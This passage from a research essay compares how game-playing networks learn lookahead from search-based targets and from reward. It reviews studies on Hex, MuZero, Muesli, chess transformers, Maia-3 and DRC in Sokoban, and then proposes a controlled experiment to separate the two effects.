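Copying a search doesn't always work this well. In 2014, Guo, Singh and others trained networks to copy the moves that MCTS chose in Atari games. According to Anthony and colleagues, these networks fell well short of the search even with 800,000 moves to learn from. The Hex network matched its search with half as many. But it played a different game and learned from full visit distributions, so it isn't clear which difference explains the better result.

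### Better and worse searches to copy

Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Gradient Search*, kept the Hex network fixed and changed the search it learned from. They compared three:

- MCTS, as in AlphaZero.
- Plain Monte Carlo search, which learns during the search which first move is best but plays out the rest of every simulation with the same fixed policy.
- Policy gradient search, which has no tree. It adjusts a temporary copy of the policy after each simulation, so later simulations follow better moves.

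The update in policy gradient search is

θ ← θ + α · V(s_L) · Σ_i ∇_θ log π(a_i | s_i)

Here s_L is the position where the simulation stops, V is the value network's estimate of it, and α is the step size. The update makes the moves of a promising simulation more probable and those of a poor one less probable.

When the trained networks played without search, they ranked in the same order as the searches used to train them. The network trained on MCTS was strongest, followed by the one trained on policy gradient search. The differences between the searches were modest at first. Across several fixed networks, policy gradient search was about 65 Elo stronger than plain Monte Carlo search, and MCTS was about 20 Elo stronger still. These differences grew during training because each network guided the search that produced its next targets.

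A better search therefore produces a stronger network of the same design. In related work on chess, Monroe and colleagues found that networks reached almost the same strength whether they learned from searches guided by convolutional networks or by transformers. They concluded that the strength of the search matters far more than the kind of network guiding it.

Policy gradient search also has features of both routes. Its update has the same form as REINFORCE, but the program applies it to many simulated continuations of one position and then trains the main network on the result. The search can produce useful training targets without building a tree. The method differs from ordinary reward-only training because the program searches from a position before the main network learns from it.

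### Better targets or better data

Search can help training by supplying better targets and by choosing better moves, which change the positions the network trains on.

The second effect would matter in the three-move chess example, where the reward-only learner got little practice at the follow-up. If a search chose the training moves, it would play the sacrifice often, and the network could then learn the follow-up from reward without copying the search's output.

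In an early experiment, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict the return from each possible action. They also removed search from training and testing, and replaced the separate policy and value outputs with a single output. In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, this version learned much more slowly than MuZero and finished with a much lower score. The researchers suspect that search gives a stronger learning signal, but the experiment did not isolate that effect because it changed the targets, the data and the way of playing all at once.

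In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested MuZero's components more carefully. They trained five variants on eight tasks, including Sokoban, nine-by-nine Go, Atari games and simulated robots. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of full MuZero. The "one-step" target comes from a search that looks only one move ahead.

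| Policy target | Moves in training chosen by | Moves in testing chosen by | Median of eight tasks | Sokoban | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | network | network | 46.7% | not listed | not listed |
| Full search | network | network | 68.5% | 69.4% | 48.8% |
| One-step | search | network | 66.7% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| Full search | search | network | 90.3% | 88.1% | 55.5% |
| Full search | search | search | 100% | 100% | 100% |

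Full-search targets alone raised the median by about 22 points, and search-chosen moves alone by 20. Together they raised it by about 44. Attributing the whole combined gain to the targets would therefore overstate their effect by a factor of two. Leela's training uses both full-search targets and search-chosen moves.

The relative importance of search-based targets and search-chosen moves differs between tasks. In Hero and Minipacman, the variant with one-step targets and search-chosen moves beat full MuZero. But targets mattered more in Sokoban and Go, the two tasks most relevant to lookahead. In Sokoban, search-chosen moves did not help with one-step targets but added almost 19 points when the network also learned from full searches.

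The zero in Sokoban is surprising, because DRC learned to solve 99% of the game's levels from reward. Sokoban can therefore be learned without a deep search, so the zero is probably due to a problem with this particular method.

One possible cause of the failure is inaccurate value estimates. Hamrick and colleagues found that replacing MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every move however improbable, made play much worse than using the policy alone. In Sokoban this happened even when the program simulated the moves perfectly. They infer that value estimates are often wrong after moves that the policy rarely plays. A one-step target depends directly on those estimates, so it could steer the policy toward bad moves. They didn't test whether this caused the failure.

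### What the one-step version still knows

The one-step version still trains on search results, so the 46.7% is not a result of reward-only training. This version learns a model that predicts the immediate reward and the value of the position after each possible move. Its search uses these predictions to compare moves, including ones the agent doesn't play, and turns the comparison into a target for the whole policy.

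DRC gets no such target, since its update uses only the return from the action it took. In the three-move example, a one-step target could favor the sacrifice before the network had ever won with it, if the value estimate for the resulting position was high. If that estimate reflected only the lost material, the target would make the sacrifice less likely, much as reward does.

Hamrick and colleagues say one could build the one-step version with a network that predicts the return from each action, so it relies very little on its model, though it isn't fully model-free. They also trained its model to predict only one step ahead, while the models in the other variants predicted five. The increase from 46.7% to 68.5% therefore reflects a change in the model's training as well as a deeper search.

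Earlier work on a related agent did include a purely model-free version, which did worse than the full agent. So did a version in which search affected only the data. The direction of the result is therefore probably right, but the MuZero experiment doesn't measure the size of the gap between search distillation and reward-only training.

### Why two steps are often enough

Hamrick and colleagues then limited how deep the search could go, without changing the number of simulations. In most tasks, depth made little difference. Even in Sokoban and Go, a search that looked two moves ahead produced reasonably strong policies, although deeper searches did better in both.

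A short search can be enough because it ends with a value estimate, which summarizes what tends to happen later. If each round of training extends the network's lookahead by the depth of the search, ten rounds with a two-step search add as much as two rounds with a ten-step search. In practice, the network learns each round's search results imperfectly, and its errors accumulate. Deep searches are most useful where value estimates near the current position are unreliable, which fits their larger benefit in Go.

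Training on a shallow search might even produce more lookahead than training on a deep one, since its targets are less likely to be too advanced for the network to learn. Hamrick and colleagues measured only strength, so their experiments can't confirm this.

They caution that if shallow planning is enough, popular test environments, possibly even Sokoban, may not require much sophisticated reasoning. Only Go and Acrobot (swinging a jointed pendulum upright) gained strongly from search at test time.

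Even a shallow search can need many simulations. The number of simulations had a strong effect on most tasks, and the Go network didn't learn with only a few. But Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Ms. Pacman, MuZero learned an effective policy with only six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions.

After training on full searches with search-chosen moves, the Sokoban network solved 85% of levels without any search, choosing each move in one pass through an ordinary convolutional network. The agent also contained a small DRC, but only in the model that simulated future moves. Hamrick and colleagues did not test whether the policy network had learned to plan, so the networks from these experiments would be worth examining.

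### Matching MuZero without a deep search

Muesli shows how far an agent can get on one-step estimates with a better update. Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, combined an ordinary policy gradient with a second loss that pulls the policy toward this target:

π′(a) = π(a) · exp(clip(A(a), −1, 1)) / z

A(a) is the advantage of action a, which the agent estimates by looking one step ahead in a learned model, and z makes the probabilities add up to one. The clip function limits the advantage to between −1 and 1, so a move that the agent underrates gains probability gradually. If the sacrifice starts at 5% and gets the highest possible advantage while both other moves get the lowest, its target probability is 28%.

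On 57 Atari games, Muesli's median score was 1,041% of human performance and MuZero's was 1,047%, a difference well within the margin of error. The two used similar networks and the same amount of play, but Muesli chose its actions directly from the policy network, without a search.

With a smaller network, Muesli beat a version that used MCTS for both acting and learning. Limiting the depth of that version's search improved it, which suggests that its learned model was too inaccurate for long simulations. Leela doesn't have this problem because its search uses the actual rules of chess.

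In Go, by contrast, Muesli won about 75% of its nine-by-nine games against Pachi, a conventional Go program, but an agent trained with MCTS did better. Muesli closed part of the gap when Hessel and colleagues let the trained agent search during testing only. Some of the benefit of search therefore came from using it during play, not from what the network had learned.

Muesli also trains on more than reward. Its model starts from a hidden layer of the policy network and predicts rewards, values and policies over several future steps, given the actions the agent took. The gradients from these predictions pass back into the layers the policy uses. When Hessel and colleagues trained the model to predict only one step ahead, performance fell. It fell further when the model no longer had to predict future policies.

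A network that learns to predict its policy five steps ahead may store information that is also useful for lookahead. But it receives the intervening actions as input, so it doesn't have to work out which ones to take. Neither Leela's loss nor DRC's includes this kind of prediction. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of search targets would need to train both networks on the same prediction task, or leave it out of both.

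### Chess networks that copied Stockfish

Chess allows another kind of comparison because people have trained similar networks on very different labels. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion move values. Their largest network, with 270 million weights, learned to predict these values and played the move with the highest prediction. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess.

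A smaller design solved 83.3% of puzzles when trained on the value of each move, 77.5% when trained on the value of each position, and 65.7% when trained only on Stockfish's best move.

The amount of training data differed along with the target, which may have made the target's effect look larger than it was. A position with 30 legal moves gives 30 move values but only one position value and one best move. When Ruoss and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal numbers of examples, the results largely confirmed that the extra data explained the advantage of move values.

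The networks also had different amounts of help during play. The network that learned to predict the best move needed one pass per turn, while the others needed one for every legal move. The position-value network evaluated the board after each legal move, so the surrounding program did the first step of lookahead for it.

All three targets came from Stockfish's search, so the experiment has no reward-only arm. It compares different ways to copy a search, and the form of the target mattered less than it first appeared to.

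Another result is more suggestive of lookahead. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights the same. Networks with two and four layers solved 54.7% and 40.5% of puzzles, while those with eight and sixteen solved 79.5% and 81.3%. Networks with 32 layers did no better. The researchers note that a network would need several layers to follow a line one move after another. But complicated heuristics can also need several layers, so this result doesn't establish how the networks solve the puzzles.

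Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so simple memorization can't explain the networks' success. Pattern matching still could, because it can also work on positions a network has never seen.

Ruoss and colleagues gave every forced mate a value of 100%, however long it took. The target didn't distinguish fast mates from slow ones, so, as with dead cells in Hex, training didn't push the network to learn the difference. In one game, their bot had a mate in three but chose a move that led to a mate in five. Such a bot may also switch between winning plans without finishing any of them.

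### Chess networks that copied people

Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 to predict human moves, using the same basic design as their Leela transformer. Maia-3 learned from blitz games on Lichess and predicted the next human move correctly 57.1% of the time, while Leela learned from visit distributions. Maia-3 and Leela both play chess and process the board in nearly the same way, so they are a better match than Leela and DRC.

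The largest Maia-3 network has 79 million weights, though, against Leela's 191 million, and it also receives both players' ratings. Monroe and colleagues also trained smaller versions, including a Maia-3 network with 5 million weights and a Leela network with 4 million, which would be a closer match in size.

Human moves also reflect lookahead. Strong players calculate before they move, even in blitz, so a network might learn to look ahead to predict their moves. It could also learn their mistakes, including missing traps. A difference between Maia-3 and Leela would therefore show the effect of copying people instead of a search, and would be weak evidence about the effects of training on reward.

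To look inside Maia-3, Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler features. They found many features that correspond to tactical ideas such as forks and pins, and each feature can be traced to particular squares. They also found that one part of the network's attention mostly reflects how pieces move, while another responds more to the overall position.

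These findings don't settle whether the network looks ahead. A feature for a fork may indicate only that a knight attacks two pieces now, not that the network has calculated what happens after one of them moves. Monroe and colleagues say that understanding how the two parts of attention support planning will take deeper analysis. Maia-3 keeps information on separate squares, as the earlier Leela network did, so researchers could repeat the patching experiments on both networks. They would have to use puzzles that both networks solve and set Maia-3 to a high rating.

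### When a reward contains a search

The two signals can easily mix, as work on chess-playing language models shows. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) compares two rewards for training such models. The sparse reward is 1 if the model names the best move and 0 otherwise. The dense reward is the probability of winning after the chosen move, as estimated by one of Ruoss and colleagues' networks.

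The training method samples several answers to the same position and reinforces those that score better than the others. If a model gives the right move 5% of the time, all of its answers in a batch of eight will be wrong about 66% of the time. Those eight answers all get the same sparse reward, so the method has no better answer to reinforce. The dense reward can still score a reasonable move above a blunder.

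This is reinforcement learning in form, but the dense reward comes from a network trained to copy Stockfish, and the paper describes the procedure as a kind of distillation. Even the sparse reward requires knowing the best move in advance.

Both rewards give full credit for a correct sacrifice at once, whether or not the model can play the rest of the line, whereas DRC's return depends on what the network does next. Models trained on these rewards therefore avoid the main difficulty of learning a sacrifice from game results. Comparing the two rewards can show the value of partial credit, but neither arm represents the kind of reward-only training used for DRC.

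### Looking inside agents trained on the same game

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) came closer to the needed comparison in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained four agents on Sokoban for 25 million moves each. MuZero used MCTS, and Thinker learned how to use a model for planning. DRC and IMPALA learned from reward without search. The researchers classed IMPALA, a convolutional network without memory, as non-planning.

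They then trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five moves, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, accuracy was 40% when the network's input was only the board and the current move, and 87% when the input also included the line that MuZero's search had visited most.

For DRC and IMPALA, the predictor was given the network's hidden activity instead, and accuracy improved moderately for both. The IMPALA result makes the DRC result hard to interpret. Chung and colleagues suggest that the hidden activity might contain plans, or might just represent the board in a form that is easier to learn from. They leave that question to interpretability research.

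The 87% also doesn't measure lookahead inside MuZero's network, because the line came from the search program. A fairer test would give the predictor the network's activity before the search began. That test would still compare agents with different architectures, and DRC was still early in its training. In Bush and colleagues' experiments, its plans took up to about 50 million moves to form.

### The experiment that is missing

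None of these studies trains one architecture on both signals from random weights and then tests it for lookahead. The controlled comparisons measure only strength.

Sokoban would be a practical setting for the missing experiment, because researchers already know how to read and change DRC's plans. They could train the same DRC design in four ways, using either reward or search results as the training signal and letting either the network or a search choose the training moves. This would separate the effect of copying a search from the effect of training on better positions. Hamrick and colleagues used only 25 simulations per move in Sokoban, so the searches need not take much computation.

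The fairest comparison would use several measures of progress. The search-trained network would have used far more computation after the same number of training moves, but would have seen far fewer positions after the same number of network passes. Researchers would also need to compare versions of the two networks that solve the same share of levels, since a stronger network might have clearer plans simply because it plays better.

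If the search-trained network formed usable plans earlier on all of these measures, that would be strong evidence that copying a search makes lookahead easier to learn. If it solved more levels but its plans were no better, it would mainly have learned heuristics from the search. If plans appeared earlier whenever a search chose the moves, whatever the training signal, the benefit would come from the positions the network practiced on.
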